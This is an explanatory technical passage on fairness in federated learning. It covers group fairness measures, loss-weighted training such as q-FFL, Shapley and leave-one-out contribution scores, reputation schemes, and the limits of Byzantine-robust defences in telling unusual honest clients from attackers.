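The standard group measures apply to yes-or-no predictions. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction, Y the truth and A the group a person belongs to:

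| Measure | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 \| A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| A = 1) |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A = 1) |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, and also P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A = 1) |

Demographic parity means that all groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose true label is positive, so it compares true positive rates. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and predictive equality requires only equal false positive rates. Studies usually report the difference in these rates between groups, so 0 is the best score.

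A model can satisfy one of these measures and fail another. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 cases of heart disease in the first and 20 in the second. A model that flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups satisfies equalized odds. But it flags 45 + 5 = 50 people in the first group and 18 + 8 = 26 in the second, which is a demographic parity gap of 24 points. A good diagnostic model should produce this gap, because the disease is more common in the first group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that comparisons between groups are meaningful only if the measure is largely unaffected by how common the outcome is in each group.

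Some studies apply these formulas to a different decision. In the work of Khandpur Singh and colleagues, Ŷ = 1 means the server accepts a client's update, so equal opportunity means that honest clients from both groups have the same false-exclusion rate. A good score on this measure doesn't show that the finished model predicts height equally well for South Asian athletes and others.

The equal-opportunity gap helps estimate the missing figure for majority clients. With the distance-based defence, the gap in the athlete data was between 0.02 and 0.03, so if the South Asian clients lost 13% of their updates, the majority clients must have lost roughly 10% to 16% of theirs. The paper also reports predictive equality, which on this reading compares how often attackers from each group get past the defence. The athlete experiment had only one attacker, so it is hard to see what that comparison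 could mean.

### What to compare the defence with

A finding can reverse depending on whether the baseline FedAvg weights clients equally or by size. In the heart data, the median with equal weights gave Switzerland about 12% of the combined update, which is 0.49 of the 25% share it gets under equally weighted FedAvg. But Switzerland holds only 6.2% of the training data, so the median roughly doubled its influence compared with FedAvg weighted by size.

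The choice of baseline also affects conclusions about accuracy. With the equally weighted geometric median, accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 65.8%, compared with 66.6% under equally weighted FedAvg (a difference within the margin of error) and 63.0% under FedAvg weighted by size. Comparing rules with the same weighting isolates the effect of the robust step, but hospitals deciding whether to adopt a defence should compare it with whatever they would otherwise use.

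Whether an attacker is present matters just as much. A full comparison needs four runs. Suppose they give these accuracies for the fourth client in the earlier example:

| | No attacker | Attacker present |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 40% |
| Defence | 52% | 50% |

With the defence, this client scores 8 points lower in a clean run and 10 points higher under attack. Which effect matters more depends on how likely an attack is.

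*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) mainly reports how much an attack widens the accuracy gap between two parts of the data, compared with the same defence before the attack. In the table above, this measure counts the fall from 52% to 50% but leaves out the 8 points already lost to the defence. The paper reports the defence's own effect separately. On census data, the trimmed mean widened the gap between common and uncommon data by 1.95 points without any attack. Wang and colleagues compare Krum with no defence, with an attacker present in both runs. Their result combines the effects of blocking the attacker and excluding honest clients, without showing how much each contributed.

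Clean runs, which have no attackers, can also overstate how often a defence excludes honest clients, because a rule that must reject someone can then reject only honest clients. In the skin-image data, Multi-Krum always rejected centre 3 in clean runs, but when centre 0 attacked, it rejected centre 0 and accepted centre 3. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect when they kept their defence's limit at four rejections and reduced the number of attackers from four to zero. The defence rejected honest clients in place of the missing attackers, while overall accuracy stayed stable.

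In attacked runs, worst-client accuracy should cover only honest clients, and the clean figure should cover those same clients. If the client at 60% in the four-client example is the attacker, the clean figure for comparison is 86%. Malkani made each skin-image centre the attacker in turn. With the median as the defence, accuracy at the worst honest centre averaged 39.2% under attack. The clean figure was 37.1% over all six centres, which would suggest that the attacks helped. Over the same honest centres it was 39.0%, so the attacks barely changed accuracy at the worst honest centre.

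### Small test sets

Switzerland has 16 test patients in the heart data, so each one accounts for 6.25 percentage points of accuracy. On a test set that small, the fourth client's fall from 60% to 52% would amount to about one patient. If the model's true accuracy for Swiss patients is 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 16) ≈ 0.12, or 12 points. Malkani trained each model 20 times and reports margins of about one point for the worst hospital in the heart data, but these cover only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from having so few test patients.

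Small test sets also make models look more unequal than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that, on average,

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

where the variance across groups divides by K − 1 rather than K. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for all four clients, and each has 16 test patients. The true variance is 0. The sampling variance at each client is 0.8 × 0.2 / 16 = 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. The worst of the four clients will typically score about 70% and the best about 90%, for a parity ratio of roughly 0.78, even though the model serves them all equally well.

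Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance. When they applied a version of the correction to a model that predicts income from census data, the differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups were no longer statistically significant. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) also finds that small samples bias equalized odds and other common measures of group fairness.

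Testing the defended and undefended models on the same patients removes some of this bias, because an unlucky sample tends to lower both scores. The comparison still depends on a handful of people, though. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* recommends publishing a confidence interval for each group rather than only a difference or a ratio, which would at least let readers see the problem.

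Some clients have too little test data to measure how well a model works for them. Malkani scores the breast cancer models by how often they correctly predict which of two patients will die sooner. Canada's test set contains one death and three usable pairs of patients, so Malkani leaves it out of the worst-region figure, along with Europe, which has two deaths. Krum's tendency to select Canada's updates is well documented, but three pairs are too few to tell whether this helped Canadian patients.

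## How do fairness-aware methods share out weight and credit?

Some methods try to make federated learning fair to clients during training. Huang and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers call fairness. Performance fairness means the model works well for every client, so methods that aim for it give extra weight to clients the model serves badly. Collaboration fairness means each client's reward matches its contribution, so methods that aim for it score the clients and then pay, reward or expel them. A client with rare data can do well under one kind of fairness and badly under the other.

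### Extra weight for clients with high loss

FedAvg minimises the average loss over all the training examples, where loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that the mixture of clients in training may not match the mixture of people who later use the model. Phones that are often charging and online, for example, supply more than their share of the training data. Since nobody knows the right mixture, they train for the worst one:

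minimise over w: max over λ of Σₖ λₖ Fₖ(w)

Here Fₖ(w) is client k's loss under the model w, and the weights λₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1. With no other limit on the weights, the worst mixture puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the method minimises the loss of the worst-served client.

The server adjusts the weights gradually. At each step, it raises client k's weight λₖ in proportion to that client's loss, then subtracts the same amount from every weight so that they add up to 1 again, without letting any fall below 0. If three clients start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, a step size of 0.3 changes their weights to about 0.24, 0.27 and 0.48.

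Mohri and colleagues tested agnostic training on census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put 413 people with doctorates, about 1% of the total, in one group and 32,148 people without in the other. Compared with ordinary training, agnostic training raised accuracy for the doctorate holders from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. A model trained on doctorate holders alone was 73.6% accurate for that group.

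The client with the highest loss has not always been neglected, because its data may be hard to predict. To show how far ordinary training can fall short, Mohri and colleagues use two clients that see the same input. The right answer is always yes at the first client, but at the second it is yes only half the time, at random. With equal amounts of data, ordinary training predicts yes with a probability of 75%, which gives losses of 0.29 and 0.84. Agnostic training predicts yes with a probability of 50%, which lowers the second client's loss to 0.69, the lowest any model can achieve on random answers, but raises the first client's loss to 0.69 as well. The average loss goes up, and most of the second client's original loss came from the randomness of its data.

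The method also suits a few large groups better than many small clients. Mohri and colleagues warn that models may generalise badly if the method treats every client in a large population separately, and suggest grouping clients, for example by native language. Grouping helps a minority only if the operator knows how to identify it.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a milder and adjustable version called q-FFL:

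minimise over w: Σₖ pₖ / (q + 1) · Fₖ(w)^(q+1)

where pₖ is the client's normal weight. The gradient of this sum is Σₖ pₖ Fₖ^q ∇Fₖ, so the method multiplies each client's pull on the model by its loss to the power q. If one client's loss is 2 and another's is 0.5, the first gets 4 times as much extra weight with q = 1 and 16 times as much with q = 2. Setting q to 0 gives the ordinary objective, and a very large q gives the agnostic one.

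In four experiments, the accuracy of the worst-served tenth of devices rose each time, with little change in the average:

| Data | q | Average accuracy | Worst-served tenth | Best-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

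Li and colleagues also reran the census test. With their larger setting of q, accuracy for doctorate holders rose from 69.9% to 74.4%, while accuracy for everyone else fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. That is a much better trade-off than in the original experiment, so how much accuracy others lose when a small group is helped depends a good deal on how the model is trained.

They also found that q-FFL spread test accuracy more evenly than giving every device an equal weight did. Their explanation is that fixed equal weights can make the model overfit devices with very little data. Under q-FFL, a device loses its extra weight once the model fits it.

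### Do these methods favour the clients that defences cut?

q-FFL often gives the most weight to clients that the median would ignore. Suppose the six clients that sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0 each have a loss equal to half the square of the value they sent, as in a simple squared-error problem. The client at 4.0 has a loss of 8, and the others have losses of about 0.5. With q = 1, q-FFL weights clients in proportion to their loss, so the client at 4.0 gets 76% of the total weight in the first step. The weighted average is 3.29, compared with a plain mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.0.

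But a client far from the others does not always have a high loss, so a hospital can lose influence to a defence and get no help from a fairness method. Suppose a model for the heart disease data gives every patient the same risk, 55.3%, the share of all 920 patients who have the disease. The Swiss hospital is again the outlier that a distance-based defence would cut. Yet its loss is the lowest of the four, at 0.61, because nearly all its patients are sick and the model puts every patient's risk above one half. Hungary has the highest loss, at 0.73. With q = 1, q-FFL would therefore give each Swiss patient 17% less weight than each Hungarian one.

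Giving devices extra weight for high loss also gives attackers an opening. In q-FFL, each device scales its update by the loss it reports, and the server divides the total by a second number that the devices also report. The formulas imply that a device claiming a large enough loss can make the next shared model almost identical to its own. *Secure Model Aggregation Against Poisoning Attacks for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the conflict more generally. Poisoned data are rare, so a method that amplifies rare data may amplify the poison, but defences that select only a few clients waste the work of the honest clients they leave out.

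### Shapley values and leave-one-out

Credit matters most when the clients are competitors. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) gives the example of banks that build a credit-scoring model together. A large bank may hold back its best data if a small rival that contributes much less gets the same model.

The simplest score is leave-one-out, the value of the full model minus its value without the client:

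LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the set of all clients, and v(S) is the value of a model trained by the clients in S, such as its accuracy on a test set. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead averages what the client adds to every possible group:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all groups S that exclude client i, |S| is the size of the group, and n is the number of clients. The result is the average amount the client adds if the clients join one at a time in random order. Shapley values add up to the value of the full model. A client that adds nothing to any group gets 0, and two clients that add the same amounts get the same score. The Shapley value is the only method that has all these properties and is also additive, meaning that scores for two separate measures of value add up to the score for their sum.

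Suppose clients A and B hold common data and client C holds rare data:

| Clients that train the model | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A or B alone | 60 |
| C alone | 10 |
| A and B | 64 |
| A and C, or B and C | 72 |
| All three | 76 |

C adds 10 if it joins first and 12 if it joins second or third, so its Shapley value is (10 + 12 + 12) / 3 = 11.3. A adds 60 if it joins first. If it joins second, it adds 4 after B or 62 after C, for an average of 33. If it joins last, it adds 4. A's Shapley value is (60 + 33 + 4) / 3 = 32.3, and B's is the same.

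Leave-one-out reverses the ranking. Without C, the model's value drops from 76 to 64, so C scores 12. Without A, it drops only to 72, because B has similar data, so A and B score 4 each. The Shapley value gives A and B credit for knowledge that either could have supplied, which makes sense for dividing a payment. Leave-one-out is better for judging which client's removal would most harm the others. If the server expelled C, the client with the lowest Shapley value, it would lose 12 points of accuracy, compared with 4 if it expelled A.

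Leave-one-out can give no credit to clients with rare data if another client holds the same data. Suppose a fourth client, D, holds the same rare data as C and adds nothing once C has joined. Removing either one alone now makes no difference, so both score 0, although removing both would still cause a loss of 12. Their Shapley values are 5.5 each. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) makes the general point that leave-one-out doesn't account for interactions between clients' data.

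An exact Shapley value requires training a model for every possible group of clients, which means 32 groups for 5 clients and more than a million for 20. One shortcut is to train a single model and combine the updates from each round in different ways, which needs extra testing but no extra training. GTG-Shapley also skips rounds in which the model barely improves, samples only some of the orders in which clients could join, and stops following an order once further clients add little. Stopping early could hurt a client with rare data, because its contribution may be too small to count if the test set contains few rare cases. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a different sampling scheme, and warns that selecting clients purely by score can keep favouring those that already score highly. To counter this, its method sometimes picks clients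 that the server has rarely tried.

### Similarity scores and reputations

Other methods avoid testing so many models by comparing each client's update with the combined one, usually by cosine similarity. Suppose A and B both send (1, 0) and C sends (0, 1). The average is (0.67, 0.33), so A and B score 0.89 and C scores 0.45. C scores low because it contributes something the others don't, which is also why its leave-one-out value is high.

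Reputation schemes turn such scores into rewards and penalties. In CFFL, proposed by Lyu and colleagues, the server tests each client's update on validation data and divides its accuracy by the total for all clients to get a share x. It then computes a reputation of sinh(5x) and averages this with the client's earlier reputation. The sinh function widens gaps, so a client with a 30% share gets about four times the reputation of one with a 10% share. Clients with higher reputations receive more of the combined update. The server expels a client whose reputation falls below a third of an equal share, or below a sixth when clients differ in how many classes of data they hold.

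*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2020) replaced the validation test with cosine similarity. In its scheme, RFFL, a client's reputation is 95% its old reputation and 5% the similarity between its latest update and the combined update. The server weights clients by reputation and permanently removes any whose reputation falls below 1/(3N), where N is the number of clients.

This creates a feedback loop for atypical clients. In the example with A, B and C, all three start with a reputation of 1/3. C's similarity is lower, so its reputation and weight drop, which moves the combined update further from C and lowers its similarity again. If the clients keep sending the same directions and the server rescales reputations to add up to 1, C falls below the threshold of 1/9 after about two dozen rounds. RFFL then removes C, the client whose removal does the most harm. Even before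 removal, a client with a lower reputation gets a poorer model under RFFL, whereas under most defences a client that loses influence still gets the same model as everyone else.

Xu and Lyu report that RFFL is fairer and more accurate than its rivals, but they measure fairness by the correlation between each client's final accuracy and its standalone accuracy, which is the accuracy of a model trained on that client's data alone. In the three-client example, standalone accuracy is 60 for A and B and 10 for C, so by this measure a fair system must give C the worst model. Li and colleagues would call the same system unfair. The experiments also don't include a client like C. In the test with unequal classes, five clients held 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 classes of handwritten digits, so the last client already had every class and no client's data were unique.

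*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer score, which measures how diverse the information in a client's update is. It needs no test data and no information from the clients other than their updates. The paper also judges its score by how well it tracks standalone accuracy. A score that tracked standalone accuracy perfectly would rank C last.

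Azz (2024), in *Fair and Robust Federated Learning Under Byzantines*, found that simple attacks on RFFL can steal reputation from honest clients until the server removes those clients. A slower attack shifts the combined update without getting anyone removed, but adding robust aggregation protected against this attack. Attacks were easier with few participants, as is usual among hospitals or banks.

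### How reliable are the scores?

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested a cosine score and GTG-Shapley, which approximates the Shapley value, on five clients training an image classifier. When the clients had very unequal data, the cosine score gave 55.6% of the credit to the client with 51.1% of the images and 5.4% to the client with 6.1%. GTG-Shapley gave them 18.7% and 19.8%, so it did not undervalue the small client.

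However, GTG-Shapley barely responded to bad data either. In another test, it gave 18.9% of the credit to a client with entirely random labels and 20.3% to one with entirely correct labels, a difference well within the variation between runs. Equal credit for a small client may therefore mostly reflect the score's inability to tell clients apart. The cosine score ranked these two clients correctly under FedAvg, at 17.3% and 21.5%, but reversed the ranking when the server used Krum, at 21.2% and 18.8%. A defence can thus distort clients' credit as well as their influence.

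This kind of instability is a known problem. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) reduces it by generating additional samples of each client's contribution, which brought the scores more than a third closer to the true values in half of the scenarios tested.

Pejo and colleagues also attacked the scores on census data. When all clients had similar data, an attacker that knew the server's test set and saw the other clients' updates raised its own leave-one-out score by 214% in one round, and its GTG-Shapley score by 103%. The attack often improved the shared model, so Pejo and colleagues question whether it should count as malicious.

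The second attack lowers a rival's score and needs only 1% to 3% of the test set. It works better against clients with distinctive data, because the attacker can then lower one client's score without lowering everyone's. On the census data, the attack shifted the target's leave-one-out score by 0.0014 when clients had similar data and by 0.0275 when they did not. The pattern was weaker for images of clothing, where the leave-one-out score shifted by 0.063 when clients had similar data and by 0.083 when they did not, while the GTG-Shapley score shifted less when the clients differed. The attacker lost more credit than its target did, and repeating the attack damaged the model enough for the server to detect it. Both attacks assume far more access than an ordinary client has.

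### The test set decides what is valuable

All the scores based on model value depend on the test set. Suppose the server's test set contains no rare cases, so adding C to A or B changes nothing. The values of A with C and of B with C fall to 60, and the value of all three falls to 64. C's leave-one-out score drops from 12 to 0. Its Shapley value drops from 11.3 to 3.3, and stays above 0 only because C still adds 10 when it joins first. If an untrained model would score 10 by guessing, and the server counted only improvements over that, C's Shapley value would be 0 too.

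*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes two newer scores that behave differently, designed for systems in which the server sees only the sum of the updates. Only a client can remove its own update from that sum, so each client has to report its own leave-one-out score and can lie about it. The Fair-Private score still relies on clients to report on themselves. It averages what a client adds when it joins first and when it joins last, then rescales the scores to add up to the full model's value. For the Everybody-Else score, each of the other clients measures how the model does without its update and with its update alone, and the server infers the remaining client's contribution from these measurements.

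Applied to the example, the four scores are:

| Score | A and B each, all cases tested | C, all cases tested | A and B each, no rare cases | C, no rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley | 32.3 | 11.3 | 30.3 | 3.3 |
| Fair-Private | 32.4 | 11.1 | 29.7 | 4.6 |
| Everybody-Else | 27.1 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 16.7 |

Fair-Private comes close to Shapley here. With three clients it needs the same eight groups as Shapley, but with 20 clients it would need only 42 groups instead of more than a million. Everybody-Else gives C much more credit, but it also gives credit to clients that contribute nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues gave up the rule that such clients must score 0 to make the method resistant to lying.

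A representative test set can have a similar effect to one that leaves rare cases out entirely. If rare cases make up 2% of the population, and so 2% of the test set, C can add at most 2 percentage points of accuracy to a model trained on A's and B's data, assuming C's data doesn't change its accuracy on common cases. In *FedAA* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2025), the server learns its aggregation weights using a test set. If that set consists mostly of the digits 0 and 1, the server learns to raise the weights of clients with many 0s and 1s, at the expense of the rest. The paper recommends a test set with equal numbers of each digit. However, its method first discards the clients whose models lie farthest from the others, and a balanced test set can't help those clients.

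The operator can also define value differently. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a server could credit clients for making the model fairer rather than more accurate. If v measured accuracy on rare cases alone, C would earn most of the credit. If v measures overall accuracy on a full test set, C is the least valuable client by Shapley value, but A or B is the least valuable by leave-one-out. If the test set has no rare cases, C is the least valuable by both methods. The clients' data are the same throughout, so which clients count as valuable depends on the operator's choice of measure and test set.

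## Can a defence tell an unusual honest client from an attacker?

Contribution scores depend on what the operator chooses to test. Most defences instead compare the updates with one another, without testing them, and discount the unusual ones. This protects honest clients only if their updates look different from malicious ones.

### Early statements of the problem

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker who takes part in a single round can plant a backdoor that works almost every time. They also argued against filtering out unusual updates, because federated learning is meant to learn from diverse people, including those with strange or low-quality data. The server should therefore accept updates that diverge sharply from the current model. A filter is useful only if it removes backdoored updates and keeps those from honest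 clients whose data are unusual.

Their attacker takes advantage of this diversity. While training its backdoored model, it minimises

α × (error on the normal task and the backdoor) + (1 − α) × (how abnormal the model looks)

where the second term can be any measure of abnormality that the server is likely to use. The more the honest updates vary, the less the attacker has to give up to look normal. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, and then the server cannot inspect individual updates at all.

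A later version of the paper adds that robust rules work by discarding updates from many honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts, treating each user as a client. With no attacker, accuracy was 16.2% using the median and 19.3% using averaging. That is a large loss for this task, but these are overall figures, so we can't tell from them which users lost most.

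*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed the tension between robustness and fairness as an open problem. It also noted that most research studied robustness, privacy and fairness separately, and called a joint understanding of all three an open challenge, which it still is. *LEAN* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning models across clients with different data, assumes that every client is honest, explicitly to avoid distinguishing Byzantine clients from unusual honest ones.

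### The same update under two tasks

Rance and Svoboda argue that no filter that uses only clients' updates can both accept every honest client and reject every attack. Their example uses six clients and the logical function OR, which takes two inputs and returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. Half of each client's examples have the input (0, 0). The other half have (0, 1) for five clients and (1, 0) for the sixth.

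| Input | Clients that hold it | Correct answer for OR | Correct answer for "copy the second input" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | All six | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Five | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | The sixth only | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |

(The paper's text and the caption of its figure disagree about which client holds which input. The argument works only with the caption's version, which is the one in the table.)

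Without a defence, the model learned OR and got every example right. With either Krum or the trimmed mean, and still no attacker, accuracy on the sixth client's data fell to 50%, because the defence removed the only update that taught the model about (1, 0). Accuracy stayed at 100% for the other five clients and was 92% overall, because (1, 0) makes up only one twelfth of the examples. Fairness methods that give extra weight to badly served clients would not help, because the defence has already removed the update they would amplify.

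Now suppose the real task is to copy the second input. The five clients' examples are correct for this task too, so they send the same updates as before. The sixth client is an attacker that trains on (1, 0) with the false answer 1, and it also sends the same update as before. The server should accept the sixth client's update if the task is OR and reject it if the task is to copy the second input, but it receives the same six updates either way, so it cannot tell from them which task is the real one.

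Deciding at random doesn't solve this problem. If the server accepts the sixth update with probability p, it wrongly excludes an honest client with probability 1 − p under OR and accepts an attacker with probability p under the other task, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

Rance and Svoboda also argue more generally that honest and malicious updates can overlap, because different data and training procedures can produce the same model. They cite Shumailov and colleagues, who produced malicious models from clean data just by changing the order of the examples. Where updates overlap, a server has to either reject some honest ones or accept some malicious ones.

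This rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't show that a typical filter is bad. The harm a filter does depends on the size of the overlap, and the OR example makes the overlap as large as possible. One client is the only source of something the model needs, and everyone else's data fit a simpler rule that contradicts it. The defence also removes one client per round even though there are no attackers. Removing any of the other five would have lost no information, since the remaining four hold the same data.

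Evidence from less artificial data is mixed. When Rance and Svoboda trained an image classifier with one attacker, Krum consistently ranked the attacker as the least trustworthy client, so its updates were easy to separate from honest ones. But some honest clients also ranked consistently below others, even though the images had been divided at random. In a second test, with handwritten digits, some honest clients held only 0s and 1s. Their models were hard to tell apart from those of backdoor attackers when reduced to two dimensions, though Rance and Svoboda warn that this reduction exaggerates the overlap.

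### How much disagreement can a defence survive?

The OR example shows that mistakes are unavoidable but not how large they must be. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and the server knows that at most two of them are attackers. Eight clients send updates that point to 0 as the best value, and the other two point to 1. If the two at 1 are attackers, the honest clients' average is 0. If they are honest and two of the clients at 0 are attackers, there are six honest clients at 0 and two at 1, so the honest average is 0.25.

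The server receives the same updates in both cases. Its safest choice is 0.125, which is wrong by 0.125 either way. If the two clients' preferred value were 10 instead of 1, the unavoidable error would be 1.25. Attackers who imitate an honest minority can therefore do more damage when such a minority may differ more from everyone else.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used the same kind of argument to prove a general limit. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B:

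average over honest clients of ‖∇Fₖ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇F(w)‖²

Fₖ is client k's loss, F is the average loss of the honest clients, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction and steepness of the slope. At the best shared model the average gradient is zero, so G measures how much the clients' gradients still differ there. B measures how fast those differences can grow as the model moves away from that point.

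B matters when some clients' data contain no information about a parameter. Suppose one client's slope is w and another's is always 0, as for a phone whose owner never types a certain word. The average slope is w/2, and each client's slope differs from it by w/2, which gives G = 0 and B = 1. Earlier theory used only G, and no fixed G can cover this case because w can grow without limit. The case arises even in fitting a straight line.

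For a well-behaved class of problems, Allouah and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and that even then, the honest clients' average loss may exceed its minimum by at least

(1 / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²) f) · G²

where f is the number of attackers, n is the number of clients and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the average loss curves. In the ten-client example, with a loss of half the squared distance from each client's preferred value, μ = 1, B = 0 and G² = 0.1875. The formula gives 0.0078, which is exactly the extra loss from being 0.125 away from the best value.

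The first condition sets the breakdown point, the share of attackers at which all guarantees fail. It is one half if B = 0, one third if B = 1 and one sixth if B = 2. To see whether this happens in practice, Allouah and colleagues gave ten honest clients one handwritten digit each and added between one and nine attackers, which reversed the direction of their updates. They tested Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median, and mixed each update with its nearest neighbours beforehand to make the rules more robust. All four failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, so ten honest clients could withstand three attackers but not four. (Mixing has its own cost. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), such preparatory steps can lower the share of attackers that a rule tolerates.)

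A defence can still work when clients differ greatly. In another experiment, on a simple regression problem, seven honest clients each held a single, different data point and faced three attackers. The trimmed mean with mixing worked against all four attacks tested.

These limits concern the average honest client, so a rule can have a good guarantee and still serve its minority clients badly. Suppose the two clients at 1 in the ten-client example are honest, and the server ignores them and chooses 0. The average honest loss is then 0.031 above its minimum, but the two ignored clients' own loss is 0.219 higher than it would be at the honest average, an increase seven times as large.

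*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) also bases a proof on two configurations of clients that an algorithm cannot tell apart.

### The price of assuming too many attackers

In practice, the server doesn't know f and has to work with a guess, written f̂. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* works out the cost of guessing too high. It rates a rule by a number κ, which limits how far the combined update can be from the honest average:

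(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest updates)

Any rule guaranteed to withstand f̂ attackers, when there are really f, has

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With 20 clients and 2 attackers, this minimum is 2/16 = 0.125 if the server guesses the number of attackers correctly. It rises to 4/14 ≈ 0.29 if the server guesses 4, and to 6/12 = 0.5 if it guesses 6, which is four times the value for a correct guess.

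The proof is closely connected to the worry about minority clients. Suppose 14 of the 20 clients send 0 and 6 send 1. A rule built to withstand six attackers has to return exactly 0, ignoring the six clients that sent 1, because the other 14 might be the only honest ones. But if the only attackers are two of the clients that sent 0, the six make up a third of the 18 honest clients, and the honest average is 6/18 ≈ 0.33.

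So f̂ is also the size of the largest group that the rule must be able to ignore when everyone else agrees. An operator who raises f̂ to be safe also accepts that the rule can ignore larger minorities. The effect on training is worse when clients differ more, because the minimum error in the paper's training result is this same factor multiplied by G².

The paper tested this with the trimmed mean, using 16 clients that trained an image classifier with ten classes. The attackers sent random noise. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

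| Assumed attackers, f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With no attackers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowered overall accuracy by 22 points when clients had very different data, but by only 2 points when their data were similar. The defence did far more harm when there were more unusual clients to exclude, although overall accuracy doesn't show which clients lost most.

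Guessing too few attackers was much worse. With four attackers and a guess of three, accuracy for clients with very different data was 11.5%, barely better than picking a class at random. Guessing four raised it to 54.6%. An operator who is unsure therefore has good reason to guess high, and honest clients with unusual data probably suffer much of the resulting harm.

With f̂ = 4 and clients whose data differed greatly, the model was also more accurate with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). This is probably because the attackers' noise was so extreme that the defence trimmed it instead of honest values.

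### How many of the rejected clients are honest?

Even a fairly accurate filter can reject more honest clients than attackers, because there are usually many more honest clients. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are attackers, 10 are minority clients and 85 are majority clients, and a filter flags 90% of attackers, 40% of minority clients and 1% of majority clients. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

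| Group | Clients | Share flagged | Expected number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Minority | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Majority | 85 | 1% | 0.85 |
| Total | 100 | | 9.35 |

About 52% of the flagged clients are honest (4.85 of 9.35). Minority clients make up about a tenth of the honest clients but 82% of the honest clients flagged.

The proportion of flagged clients that are honest depends heavily on how common attackers are. It would be about 84% with 1 attacker and 89 majority clients, but only about 21% with 20 attackers and 70 majority clients. The filter is the same in both cases and rejects a minority client 40% of the time. Where attacks are rare, a flag is weak evidence of malice, and permanently expelling every flagged client would mostly remove honest ones.

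### What the argument leaves out

Rance and Svoboda's argument applies to a server that sees only updates. A server may have other information, some of which could help it tell the honest client from the attacker.

In the OR example, the server could tell whether the sixth client was honest or an attacker if it had a small trusted dataset with even one correctly labelled (1, 0). It could test the model on that input with and without the client's update and see which version gave the right answer. A trusted dataset containing only (0, 0) and (0, 1) would not help, because both tasks give the same answers on those inputs. The server therefore needs examples of the data that makes the minority client unusual.

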